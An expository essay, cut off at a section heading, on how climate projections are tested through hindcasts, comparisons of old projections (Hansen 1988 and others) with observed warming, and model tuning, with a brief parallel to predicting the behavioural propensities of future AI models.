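# Hindcasting and emergent constraints in validating climate projections, and their counterparts for predicting AI behaviour

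## How climate models project warming, and why projections are hard to test

A climate projection is a conditional prediction of how much the Earth will warm, and how rainfall, ice and sea level will change, if greenhouse gases follow a certain path over the coming decades. Projections come from climate models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. They reach governments mainly through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Scientists cannot yet check a projection for 2100 against the actual climate of that year, so they test the models indirectly. One method is hindcasting, which means simulating a past period and comparing the result with the record. Another is the emergent constraint, an estimate of a future response based on its correlation, across many models, with something measurable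 today. Researchers who want to predict the behaviour of AI models that do not exist yet face a similar problem.

### What a climate model computes

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes and advances in short time steps. At each step it calculates how much air, water, heat and moisture passes between neighbouring boxes. Most of the equations are established physics, such as the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, point out that the equations for the atmosphere are almost identical to those in hurricane forecasting models.

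The boxes in climate models are large. James Hansen's group at NASA published one of the first modern climate models in 1988. Its grid was eight degrees of latitude by ten of longitude, with nine layers of air (Hausfather 2017, *How well have climate models projected global warming?*). A typical recent model has roughly 200 by 200 boxes in each of 100 layers, or four million in all, and tracks about ten quantities in each box. Even with 200 boxes around the equator, each box there is about 200 kilometres wide.

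Clouds are far smaller than that, so the equations of motion cannot produce them on such a grid. Modellers instead use a parameterisation, an approximate formula that takes quantities the model does compute, such as the average temperature and humidity of a box, and estimates ones it does not, such as how much of the box is cloudy and how much sunlight the cloud reflects. The formula often cannot be derived from first principles, so two groups can choose different formulas that are both defensible and both give roughly the right clouds for today's climate. Yet low cloud may thin out quickly with warming in one model and hardly at all in the other. Low cloud reflects sunlight, so the first simulated planet absorbs more heat and ends up hotter. According to Williamson and colleagues, changing a parameterisation in one part of a model can also alter the simulated state of another part, for reasons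 that are not always clear.

### Forcing, feedback and sensitivity

Radiative forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance caused by something outside the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. Extra carbon dioxide has a positive forcing because it traps heat. Aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, have a negative forcing overall because they reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in the IPCC's 2021 assessment, estimates that doubling carbon dioxide from its 1750 level produces a forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre, plus or minus 0.47. It puts the total human forcing between 1750 and 2019 at 2.72, with a range from 1.96 to 3.48. Most of that uncertainty comes from aerosols.

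How much warming follows from a forcing depends on the planet's response. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, write the energy balance as

R = F + λT

where R is the net flow of energy into the planet, F is the forcing and T is the rise in global mean temperature. The feedback parameter λ (lambda) is the change in that flow for each degree of warming. It is negative in a stable climate, since a warmer Earth sheds more energy to space. Warming stops when R is back at zero, which happens at T = −F/λ. With the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide in place of F, that temperature is the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual global warming after carbon dioxide doubles.

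Feedbacks make λ hard to estimate. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas; melting snow exposes darker ground; and clouds change in ways that differ from region to region. Forster and colleagues add up such processes and estimate λ at −1.16 watts per square metre per degree, with a 90% range from −1.81 to −0.51. Dividing 3.93 by the magnitudes of these values gives a central estimate of 3.4°C of warming, with a range from 2.2°C to 7.7°C. The range extends further above the central estimate than below it because a small error in λ becomes a large error in the warming when λ is close to zero. Clouds contribute more to the uncertainty than any other feedback. The IPCC's range is narrower because it also draws on historical warming, ancient climates and emergent constraints. Its best estimate of ECS is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to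 5°C.

The ocean takes centuries to warm fully, so ECS describes a state centuries away. The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year for about 70 years. Forster and colleagues estimate it at 1.8°C, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C. TCR is closer to conditions this century, when forcing is still changing and the ocean is still warming in response.

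The ECS of a full model is usually approximated, because reaching equilibrium takes thousands of simulated years and few groups can run a model that long. The usual shortcut, which Zelinka and colleagues followed, is to quadruple carbon dioxide abruptly, run the model for 150 years and plot R against T. A straight line fitted to the points and extended to where R would be zero gives the final warming for a quadrupling, and half of that is the ECS for a doubling. Strictly speaking, this is an "effective" sensitivity. It tends to be too low because λ weakens in many models as warming continues. Williamson and colleagues cite a study in which true equilibrium values were higher by a median of 17%.

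### Why the models give different futures

Climate models can be compared only if they run the same experiments. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) exists so that modelling centres around the world can feed the same inputs into their different models, as its organisers Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues explain in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (2026). A set of models from different groups, all run on one experiment, is called a multi-model ensemble. The IPCC used results from CMIP3 in its 2007 report, CMIP5 in its 2013 report and CMIP6 in its 2021 report (the numbering skips four).

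Model estimates of ECS have not converged. In the models behind the 2007 report, ECS ranged from 2.1 to 4.4°C, by Hausfather's figures. Zelinka and colleagues give a range of 2.1 to 4.7°C for CMIP5 and 1.8 to 5.6°C for 27 CMIP6 models, ten of which lie above 4.5°C. The average rose from 3.3°C in CMIP5 to 3.9°C in CMIP6. The growth in the spread is statistically significant, but the rise in the average is not, partly because Zelinka and colleagues averaged together closely related models from the same centre before testing. They trace the higher values mainly to low clouds outside the tropics. Forster and colleagues report that in some models the change in cloud feedback emerged from efforts to make those clouds look more like satellite observations. A better match with the present therefore does not necessarily bring projections closer together. The high values may still be wrong, since some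 of the most sensitive models fit recent warming and ancient climates less well than models in the middle of the range.

More than 30 centres are expected to take part in CMIP7, the current generation. *All things CMIP7* (2026), a notice from the European climate-modelling project EERIE, records that early CMIP7 results were only just reaching seminars in November 2026. Most of the literature on sensitivity is still about CMIP5 and CMIP6.

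Scientists also build ensembles from a single model by running it many times with different values for the uncertain numbers in its parameterisations. These are called perturbed-parameter ensembles, and the project climateprediction.net and Britain's Met Office both built them with the model HadCM3. They explore one model's settings thoroughly but keep its formulas fixed, whereas a multi-model ensemble varies the formulas too.

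The runs in an initial-condition ensemble differ only in their starting state, so the spread between them measures internal variability, the fluctuations, such as El Niño, that the climate produces without any forcing. *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) shows 49 runs of one model in which eight-year averages of winter rainfall over the Mediterranean still varied across a range of about 17%. Because the real Earth provides only one run, a model without any errors would still miss the record by some margin of this sort, and a poor model could match part of it by luck.

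The spread of an ensemble measures how much projected warming varies across defensible modelling choices, and the true answer can fall outside it. Stainforth and colleagues object to reading the spread as a probability distribution because, they argue, no combination of formulas, parameter values and starting states available to modellers would reproduce the real climate in every respect that matters. If all the models lack the same process, they can agree and still be wrong, so 3 to 4°C of warming is not necessarily probable just because most models project it.

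### Weather forecasts can be scored

Weather forecasters use much the same physics and the same kind of parameterisations as climate modellers, but they can also check their forecasts against the weather that follows, and the forecasts have become steadily better. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a record going back to 1981 of how many days ahead its forecasts stay useful, measured as the number of days before the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns drops below 80%. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the centre upgraded its model in November 2024, skill improved in 73% of the comparisons on two standard measures. The new version also sometimes produced rather extreme scenarios in single members of the forecast ensemble, which the centre expected to correct in a later version. All of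 this took less than a year, and thousands of forecasts have gone through the same cycle of prediction, scoring and repair.

Climate modellers cannot work this way, for two reasons. First, a projection may concern a date fifty years away, and modellers will have replaced the model that produced it long before then. Second, nobody has measured a climate with far more carbon dioxide. Weather forecasting is closer to interpolation, as Stainforth and colleagues put it, because tomorrow's weather usually resembles something in the archive. A proven record for the twentieth century would therefore not establish that a climate model is reliable for the twenty-first. Stainforth and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to turn model output into probabilities for the real world by calibrating it against past observations.

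That conclusion is strongest for local and regional detail. For global mean temperature, Stainforth and colleagues accept that agreement with much simpler energy-balance calculations gives the models some support, and since they wrote, more of the old projections have come due and can be checked. Weather forecasts also test parts of climate models, at least the processes that play out within days. If a parameterisation puts clouds in the wrong place, the error will soon show up in the forecast scores. But a daily forecast doesn't directly show how the same clouds respond to three degrees of warming, and it barely tests the deep ocean, the ice sheets or the carbon cycle.

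### Projections, forecasts and hindcasts

A forecast states in advance what will happen, while a projection states what will happen under an assumed path of emissions or forcing, without predicting that the path will be followed. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven paths for the current generation of models, ranging from a rollback of present climate policies to a future in which people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. The same group now considers the highest emissions in the CMIP6 set implausible, given cheaper renewable energy and the policies that governments have adopted since. Because those emissions did not come about, the models that ran on that path have not failed a test, and whether they would have been right remains unknown.

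A projection can miss real temperatures because the model responds wrongly to forcing, or because people emitted more or less than the scenario assumed. Hausfather describes a trade-off between hindcasts and forecasts. In a hindcast, modellers can use the actual greenhouse gas levels and volcanic eruptions, which removes most of the second kind of error, but they knew the temperature record when they built the model. In a forecast, they could not have tuned the model to match the outcome because they did not know it yet, but they had to guess the emissions.

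Climate scientists can test their models in four ways. They can compare old projections with the warming that followed, which is the cleanest check but comes too late for the models now in use. They can simulate the twentieth century, for which measurements are plentiful, but modellers have already seen those measurements when they adjust uncertain parameters, a practice known as tuning. They can simulate ice ages and warm periods of the distant past, when the climate changed much more, but they have to infer the temperatures from proxies such as ice and sediment. Finally, they can use the differences among models to find present-day quantities that correlate with the future response, though this works only if the correlation also holds for the real Earth.

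### The question for AI models

With AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, the corresponding question concerns propensities. A propensity is how often a model tends to behave in a certain way, whereas a capability is something it is able to do. A model may be able to write a persuasive lie but almost never write one unasked, so testing its capability reveals little about its propensity. Developers can change propensities by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, but they may unintentionally change others too. Predicting the result early has practical benefits. A developer can change the training data and methods cheaply before training a model, but much less so after a long and expensive training run. Before release, a developer might examine some thousands of conversations, while users may later have many millions,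 so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing could occur every day in use. In both fields, nobody has yet observed the conditions of interest. Those conditions arrive within months for AI and decades for climate, but AI developers have no counterpart to the equations of fluid motion that would carry over from one model to the next.

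## Old projections compared with the warming that followed

Scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, and the earliest can now be checked against several decades of measurements. The fullest check is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues. They searched the literature up to the early 1990s for papers that gave both a series of future global temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels on which it was based. Eleven papers qualified, with 14 projections in total. Hausfather and colleagues added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports (1990, 1995 and 2001), which made 17. They left the 2007 report's projection out of the main count because there were only ten years of data to compare it with.

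Most of the projections came from energy-balance models, which calculate the planet's temperature from its forcing without simulating weather. The IPCC's first three reports also used simple models of this kind, adjusted to match the results of larger ones. Only a few projections, such as those Hansen's group published in 1988, came directly from a three-dimensional model.

Hausfather and colleagues judged each projection only on the years after its publication, up to 2017 or to the projection's last year if that came sooner. They compared its warming trend with those in five observational records and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the interval included zero, they called the projection consistent with observations. The model trends are about 7% too high for a like-for-like comparison because they use air temperatures everywhere, whereas the observational records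 use water temperature at sea.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent on this test. Four had too much warming and three had too little.

### Separating the physics from the emissions guess

Most of the projections overestimated atmospheric carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million, and in eight of the 17 the total forcing rose clearly faster or more slowly than it did in reality. Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second test, on how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing.

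The reasoning follows from the energy balance R = F + λT. While the planet is warming, R is mostly heat going into the ocean. Over a few decades it is roughly proportional to the warming, so R ≈ κT, where κ (kappa) stands for how readily the deep ocean takes up heat. Putting this into the energy balance gives

κT = F + λT, and so T = F / (κ − λ)

Since λ is negative, the denominator is positive. Both κ and λ describe the physics of the planet or the model, and emissions enter only through F. If a modeller assumes twice the real forcing, the model produces twice the warming, and the ratio of the two does not change. Multiplying that ratio by the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide turns it into a temperature, which Hausfather and colleagues call the implied transient climate response:

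implied TCR = F2x × ΔT / ΔF, with F2x = 3.7 watts per square metre

If the real world warms by 0.2°C a decade while forcing rises by 0.4 watts per square metre a decade, its implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.2 / 0.4, or 1.85°C. A projection with 0.3°C of warming and 0.6 watts per square metre of added forcing a decade would overestimate the warming by 50% but have the same implied TCR.

Because the real forcing is uncertain, Hausfather and colleagues combined 1,000 estimates of its history with the five temperature records. They counted only human forcing, since a volcanic eruption cuts forcing sharply for a short time without a proportional drop in temperature.

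Fourteen of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on implied TCR. Mitchell's 1970 projection and one of Hansen's from 1988 were too high, and Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection was too low. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, attributes Rasool and Schneider's error mainly to their calculation leaving out stratospheric adjustment and the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. Schneider noted the problem in 1975, and the projection he published with Thompson in 1981 was far more accurate.

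Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change at all. These are the middle estimates for some of the projections:

| Projection | Skill on temperature over time | Skill on temperature per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
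| Sawyer 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The average score over all 17 projections is 0.69 in both columns. Accounting for forcing greatly raised the scores of Hansen's Scenarios A and B and the 1990 IPCC report, but it lowered the scores of several models from the early 1970s by about as much in total.

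### Hansen's three scenarios

The best-known of these projections are the three in *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988). Hansen used them in his testimony to the US Senate that June. Scenario A assumed fast-growing emissions and was meant as an upper extreme, while Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. Scenario B fell between them, and Hansen's group considered it the most plausible.

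Scenario B overestimated the warming after publication by about 54%. By Hausfather's figures, its carbon dioxide was nearly right, at 401 parts per million in 2016 against a measured 404, so the error came from the other gases. Hansen's group drew up the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs, and assumed that CFCs would keep increasing. Gavin Schmidt (2018) writes in *30 years after Hansen's testimony* that this mistake accounts for almost all of the net error in forcing, because too much methane and nitrous oxide offset human influences that the model lacked.

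Hausfather and colleagues estimate that Scenario B's forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about a fifth more per unit of forcing than the central estimate for the real planet. That difference is within the margin of error, so Scenario B passes the second test. But the emissions guess explains only a little over half of the overshoot, and the rest seems to come from the model being somewhat too sensitive. Schmidt scales Scenario B's trend down by 20 to 30% to allow for the excess forcing and gets 0.20 to 0.22°C a decade, very close to the observed 0.19 to 0.21°C. Removing a 20 to 30% excess, however, means dividing by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23°C, a little above the observations. Schmidt suggests that an ECS of about 3.6°C would have fitted better than the model's 4.2°C.

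The model passed even though its ECS of 4.2°C is above the IPCC's present likely range, so thirty years of warming evidently cannot rule out a sensitivity that high. How much of the overshoot came from emissions and how much from the model's physics also depends on the estimate of real forcing. In 2017 Hausfather put the excess forcing in Scenario B at only about 10%. If that is right, more of the overshoot would be due to the model's own error.

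Implied TCR becomes unreliable in Scenario C. Forcing was roughly constant after 2000, but the model's ocean was still adjusting to the earlier forcing, so the temperature could keep rising. ΔT then grows while ΔF does not, and their ratio rises even though the physics is unchanged. The formula T = F / (κ − λ) holds only while forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean has barely warmed. Very fast growth in forcing lowers the ratio, because the temperature lags further behind. Hausfather and colleagues regard this as a minor issue for most of the 17 projections, whose forcing grew at no more than 1.3 times the real rate.

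### Two omissions that cancelled

Some of the projections from the 1970s got the temperature about right partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. Manabe, Mitchell and Benson in 1970 and Broecker in 1975 all assumed that the atmosphere warms at once to match the forcing. The ocean delays the warming by absorbing heat, so their models responded too strongly. They also counted only carbon dioxide among human influences, so their forcing was too low.

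The sizes can be roughly worked out for Broecker, who used a sensitivity of 2.4°C. In a model without any ocean delay, ECS and TCR are the same number, and 2.4 is a third higher than the IPCC's estimate of 1.8°C for TCR. On the other side, Nic Lewis, in a comment published with a critique by McKitrick (2020), points out that total forcing since 1970 has grown more than 50% faster than the forcing from carbon dioxide alone. A model with only carbon dioxide would therefore have at most two-thirds of the real forcing. Multiplying 1.33 by 0.67 gives 0.89, so two errors of about a third each leave the warming only 11% too low. Broecker's carbon dioxide also rose too fast, reaching 424 parts per million in 2016, which would close some of the remaining gap. (The size of the second error is less certain than this suggests. Hausfather wrote in 2017 that the other greenhouse gases and the aerosols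 had largely cancelled since 1970.)

In *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*, Broecker (2017) called his own earlier analysis flawed. He had expected natural cooling to give way to natural warming, which carbon dioxide would amplify. Warming did follow in 1976 and 1977.

Mitchell's case is the clearest. His was the only 1970s projection with carbon dioxide growth close to what happened, and it ranks second of all 17 on temperature alone, but its implied TCR is too high. Sawyer, at Britain's Met Office, did well on both tests. He expected 0.6°C of warming between 1969 and 2000, and the records show 0.51 to 0.56°C. Schmidt considers even that result somewhat lucky.

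### How strong the evidence is

A projection counts as consistent unless the data rule it out, so a short record or a large uncertainty makes it easier to pass. For the IPCC's 2001 projection, the skill score on forcing could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98. The 17 projections are also not independent of one another, because three come from a single model and all are tested against much the same few decades of weather.

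McKitrick, an economist, objects that regressing temperature on forcing can produce error bars that are far too small. Forcing climbs without returning to any fixed trend line, while temperature, by his tests, fluctuates around one. When he instead compared year-to-year changes in the two, the models still agreed with the observations, but only because the range for observed TCR now included zero, negative and implausibly high values. He concludes that the records are too short to estimate TCR at all.

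He is probably right that the published precision is overstated. But his alternative has a serious drawback, which he acknowledges. Taking yearly differences discards much of the information in the data and leaves mostly short-term fluctuation, while the evidence about TCR lies in the slow rise of both series over decades. The wide intervals therefore reflect the method as well as the data.

McKitrick also removed the estimated effects of El Niño and the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo from the observations. This lowered the warming trend for 1988 to 2017 from 0.20 to 0.15°C a decade, which Scenario B overshot significantly. But he did not remove the effect of the hypothetical 1995 eruption included in Scenario B. His last argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that the 1970s were unusually cold and a natural fluctuation may have added to the warming from then until about 2008. A model without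 that fluctuation would need too high a sensitivity to match the record.

### The record warmth of 2023 to 2025

Warming has sped up, whereas it should have slowed if a temporary natural fluctuation had made the old projections look more accurate than they were. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives a warming trend since 1984 of 0.23°C a decade in NASA's record, against 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15°C in Hansen's Scenarios A, B and C. Scenario B's trend was 47% above NASA's with data up to 2017, but is 26% above it with eight more years of data. None of these figures allows for the excess forcing.

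Later projections now err in the opposite direction. Zeke Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations* (The Climate Brink, December 2025) compares the last three CMIP generations with temperatures through most of 2025. The CMIP3 models, run around 2004, match the trend since 1970 almost exactly, but they used historical forcings up to 2000, so the first thirty years of that match are a hindcast. Observed warming starts to exceed the models' range for trends that begin between about 2002 and 2004, depending on the temperature record. Warming in the CMIP5 models is about 10% too fast since 1970 but too slow over the past 18 years. In CMIP6, which includes a group of unusually sensitive models, warming is 23% too fast since 1970 but about right since the mid-2000s.

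The world warmed by about 0.4°C a decade over the 15 years to 2025. Hausfather thinks natural variability probably caused part of that, because the period began with a strong La Niña, which cools the globe, and had an El Niño near its end. He puts the human-caused rate closer to 0.27°C a decade. An earlier gap between models and observations gives reason for caution. It opened when warming seemed to stall between 1998 and 2012, and later largely vanished. The present gap is larger, with observations warmer than the models rather than cooler. Hausfather thinks it is too early to tell whether the older models are too cool.

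### Regional trends

Energy-balance models without winds, rain or ocean currents predicted global mean temperature about as well as Hansen's three-dimensional model, so predicting it well is little evidence that a model has the winds or the rain right. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well modern models reproduce a wider set of trends. These are mainly hindcasts run with observed forcings, so a mismatch could come from errors in the forcing data but not from a wrong guess about emissions.

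Simpson and colleagues list 27 climate features. They class ten as successes for the models, including global temperature, total water vapour and Arctic warming. For seven more, the models get the direction of change right but its size wrong. Six are outright discrepancies and four are uncertain. Some past discrepancies turned out to be errors in the observations or the comparison. For example, an apparent increase in winter cold extremes in the northern hemisphere disappeared when researchers accounted for changes in where the measurements came from. Simpson and colleagues also warn that a mismatch is easier to publish than a match, and that anyone who checks enough regions and variables will find some mismatches by chance.

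Several of the remaining mismatches are hard to explain that way. In models, the air near the ground in dry regions grows moister as it warms, but measurements show no increase on average. Summers in western and central Europe have become hotter and drier faster than the models can account for. The models also fail to reproduce the strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic since 1951. *Climate models struggle to simulate observed North Pacific jet trends* (Patterson and O'Reilly, 2025) found that the winter jet over the North Pacific has moved north since 1979 faster than in any of the coupled models it examined.

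The most prominent discrepancy is in the tropical Pacific. Most models simulate more warming on the eastern side than on the western side over recent decades, but the western side has warmed more. Simpson and colleagues compared the observed change in the east–west contrast from 1979 to 2023 with 495 simulations. Only one simulation had a trend as strong as the average observational estimate, and only 20 had a trend as strong as the lowest estimate.

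Models that simulate more warming in the eastern Pacific also tend to simulate more global warming, and Simpson and colleagues think this is probably why some models run too warm. Yet the planet has warmed more than this relationship would predict from the small warming observed in the eastern Pacific. Some of the agreement between modelled and observed global temperature may therefore come from compensating errors, with too much warming in the Pacific offsetting too little elsewhere.

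## Simulating the twentieth century with models tuned to it

Hindcasts of the years since 1850 do not require guessing emissions, but a good match is weaker evidence if knowledge of past warming influenced how modellers built the model. It can do so most directly through tuning, in which modellers adjust uncertain parameters to match selected observations.

### How modellers tune a model

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes three stages of tuning. Modellers first tune a single parameterisation, often in a version of the model with just one column of air, by comparing it with a much finer simulation of the same clouds. Next they tune each component separately, running the atmosphere over observed sea surface temperatures and the ocean under prescribed winds and rainfall. Finally they couple the components and adjust again, because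 the coupled model may drift from a realistic climate even if each component worked well alone.

Modellers mainly tune the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. Before industrialisation the planet lost about as much energy as it absorbed, and a model of that period should do the same. An error of 1 watt per square metre typically shifts a coupled model's temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C, depending on the model's sensitivity. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, give or take several watts, so changing their effect by 5% is enough to remove the error without contradicting observations.

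This is why modellers mostly adjust clouds. They often change the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, there is less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Modellers look for a speed at which the two flows balance.

Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 reported adjusting parameters to get properties such as this balance right. Seventy per cent rated the balance a decisive target, against 26% for global mean temperature. About two-thirds frequently adjusted the formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals, and about half adjusted those for convection.

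Some of this tuning makes one error cancel another. The energy balance has to be right to within a few tenths of a watt, but many models save computing time by not calculating radiation at every step, and this alone causes an error of several watts. Hourdin and colleagues regard some compensation as unavoidable, and even desirable, in current models. But it makes a heavily tuned model harder to improve. When modellers replace a parameterisation with a better one, the match with observations may get worse, because the old error was offsetting another that is still there.

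However, tuning cannot make a model fit everything. Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017) point out in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* that the CMIP5 models had pre-industrial global temperatures from 12.0 to 14.8°C, although the real value is known to within about half a degree. Many models also produce a second band of tropical rain in the Pacific, on the wrong side of the equator, and years of tuning have not removed it. Improving one feature often makes another worse, so modellers must decide which matters more.

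Whether tuning also changes a model's sensitivity seems to depend on the model. In *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues tuned the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's model in three plausible ways and found a smaller effect on climate sensitivity than they had expected. Two years later, a corrected version of the same model was far less stable.

### How far they use the warming record

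Modellers disagree about whether it is legitimate to tune models to past warming. In the survey by Hourdin and colleagues, 35% of centres rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, while 30% would not consider it at all. Some wanted to reserve the record for independent testing, and others thought it too valuable to ignore.

Tuning a model directly to the record takes a lot of computing time, because the ocean has to settle for centuries of simulated time before a run of the twentieth century can begin. Short runs of the atmosphere alone are enough to estimate the model's forcing and feedback, so a group can instead tune these toward values that should produce the right warming, without simulating the century.

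According to Schmidt and colleagues, none of the six US centres tuned directly to the temperature trend or to a preferred sensitivity, but several used knowledge of the trend indirectly. The Department of Energy's group checked that its model was warmer under the forcings of 2000 than under those of 1850. It also adjusted the effect of aerosols on clouds if the resulting cooling exceeded 1.5 watts per square metre, which it considered inconsistent with the observed warming. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) used a similar limit and treated a "reasonable" historical trend as its main measure of success, but did not try to tune for it.

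The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton came closer to explicit tuning. It used short runs to estimate how much its new model, CM3, would warm, and chose a version with an estimate about 15% lower than the previous model's. The previous model had simulated past warming reasonably well, so CM3 should have too. But the short runs predicted the full model's warming poorly, and CM3 warmed less than the real world, whereas the previous model had warmed more.

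Later experiments at GFDL showed how CM3 could have matched the temperature record. The model's aerosols cooled the planet too much by altering clouds, and this cooling depended heavily on the size at which cloud droplets start to fall as rain. A smaller threshold gave more realistic warming, but Hourdin and colleagues report that it had to be smaller than measurements of real clouds support.

The record can also shape a model without anyone changing a parameter to fit it. A group may stop adjusting a sensitive parameter once the warming looks right, or leave out an uncertain process because the model does well without it. Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues called the match with twentieth-century warming "something of a show-stopper", because a model that lacked it would probably never be published. They thought the match had therefore lost its value as a measure of model quality.

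They may have overstated how strictly modellers apply this filter. RealClimate (2016) disputes a press article's claim that nearly every model had been calibrated "precisely" to twentieth-century records, and notes that many groups deliberately leave trends out of their tuning so they can test their models against them later. The CMIP5 results support this to some extent. Schmidt and colleagues observe that past warming varied widely across those models, which would not have happened if every group had rejected models that missed the record.

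### Different sensitivities, same past warming

Models should differ a good deal in how much past warming they simulate, even if they all use the same forcing. In the formula T = F / (κ − λ), T is the warming, F the forcing, κ the ocean heat uptake and λ the feedback. The ranges Hourdin and colleagues give for κ and λ allow the denominator to be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.0 watts per square metre per degree. A forcing of 1.7 watts per square metre, roughly the average in models for 2003, would therefore produce between 0.6 and 1.5°C of warming. Yet the models in the IPCC's 2007 report matched the observed temperatures more closely than these ranges would suggest.

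Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found a reason by comparing the forcing and sensitivity of a wide range of models that had simulated the twentieth century. The total human forcing differed between models by a factor of two, and the more sensitive models tended to have less forcing. Most of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold.

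The following example, with invented but plausible numbers, shows why this matters for projections. Rearranging the formula for implied TCR gives

warming ≈ TCR × F / 3.7

Suppose that two models have the same greenhouse forcing but very different aerosols:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TCR (°C) | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Past greenhouse forcing (watts per square metre) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Past aerosol forcing | −0.6 | −1.6 |
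| Total past forcing | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Past warming (°C) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Warming under a future forcing of 5 (°C) | 1.9 | 3.2 |

Both models show 0.9°C of past warming, so the temperature record cannot be used to choose between them. Under a common future forcing of 5 watts per square metre, they differ by 1.3°C. If aerosols and greenhouse gases kept growing in the same proportion, both models' total forcing would rise by the same factor and their warming would continue to match. But aerosol cooling has roughly levelled off since the 1970s, and governments want cleaner air, while carbon dioxide keeps accumulating. As aerosols come to matter less, Model B's aerosol cooling, which may be too strong, offsets less of its high sensitivity.

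Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found the same tendency in CMIP3, with a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and total forcing. The energy balance accounts for the direction. If the ocean is absorbing Q watts per square metre after a warming of T, the total forcing must have been

F = Q + 3.7T / ECS

Knutti used 0.7 watts per square metre for Q and 0.7°C for T. A model with an ECS of 2°C then needs a forcing of 2.0 watts per square metre to match the record, while one with an ECS of 4.5°C needs only 1.3.

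To see how much the correlation mattered, Knutti ran a simpler climate model many times, with sensitivities from 1 to 7°C and different strengths of aerosol cooling. He then selected sets of runs with different correlations between sensitivity and forcing. A correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread in warming by about 20%. A correlation of −0.8 cut the spread over the twentieth century by more than half, but made little difference by 2100, when greenhouse gases dominated. So compensation makes an ensemble's spread understate the uncertainty about past warming, but has much less effect on its range of long-term projections.

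Knutti was more concerned about what the models left out. Only seven of the 23 CMIP3 models included the main effect of aerosols on clouds. If the missing effects added just 0.5 watts per square metre of cooling, the models would no longer match past warming, and restoring the match would require raising their average ECS by at least 2°C, to 5.2°C. Knutti thought it more likely that the total aerosol effect was small. He saw nothing wrong with the correlation itself, since modellers may use observed warming to narrow down their models just as they use sea ice or El Niño. (Whether the same warming can then also count as evidence for the models is a matter of philosophical dispute.)

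The correlation does not prove that anyone tuned a model to the record. In any set of models that match the same warming, those with higher sensitivity must have lower forcing or more ocean heat uptake, whether or not they were tuned. *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, a later analysis of coupled models, also found that they reproduced the temperature record well but for different reasons, and that differences in how they store and transport heat mattered considerably, as did forcing.

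The pattern was weaker in CMIP5. Schmidt and colleagues give correlations between sensitivity and the strength of aerosol cooling of 0.24 for CMIP3 and 0.19 for CMIP5, and consider both too low to be evidence of general tuning. The contrast with Knutti's −0.5 may be smaller than it looks, because Schmidt and colleagues looked at aerosol forcing rather than total forcing. If their figures are squared correlations, the first would also almost match Knutti's, since 0.5 squared is 0.25. In CMIP6, several individual models combine strong aerosol cooling with high sensitivity, but the combination doesn't reproduce the record very well.

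### Lowering a model's sensitivity on purpose

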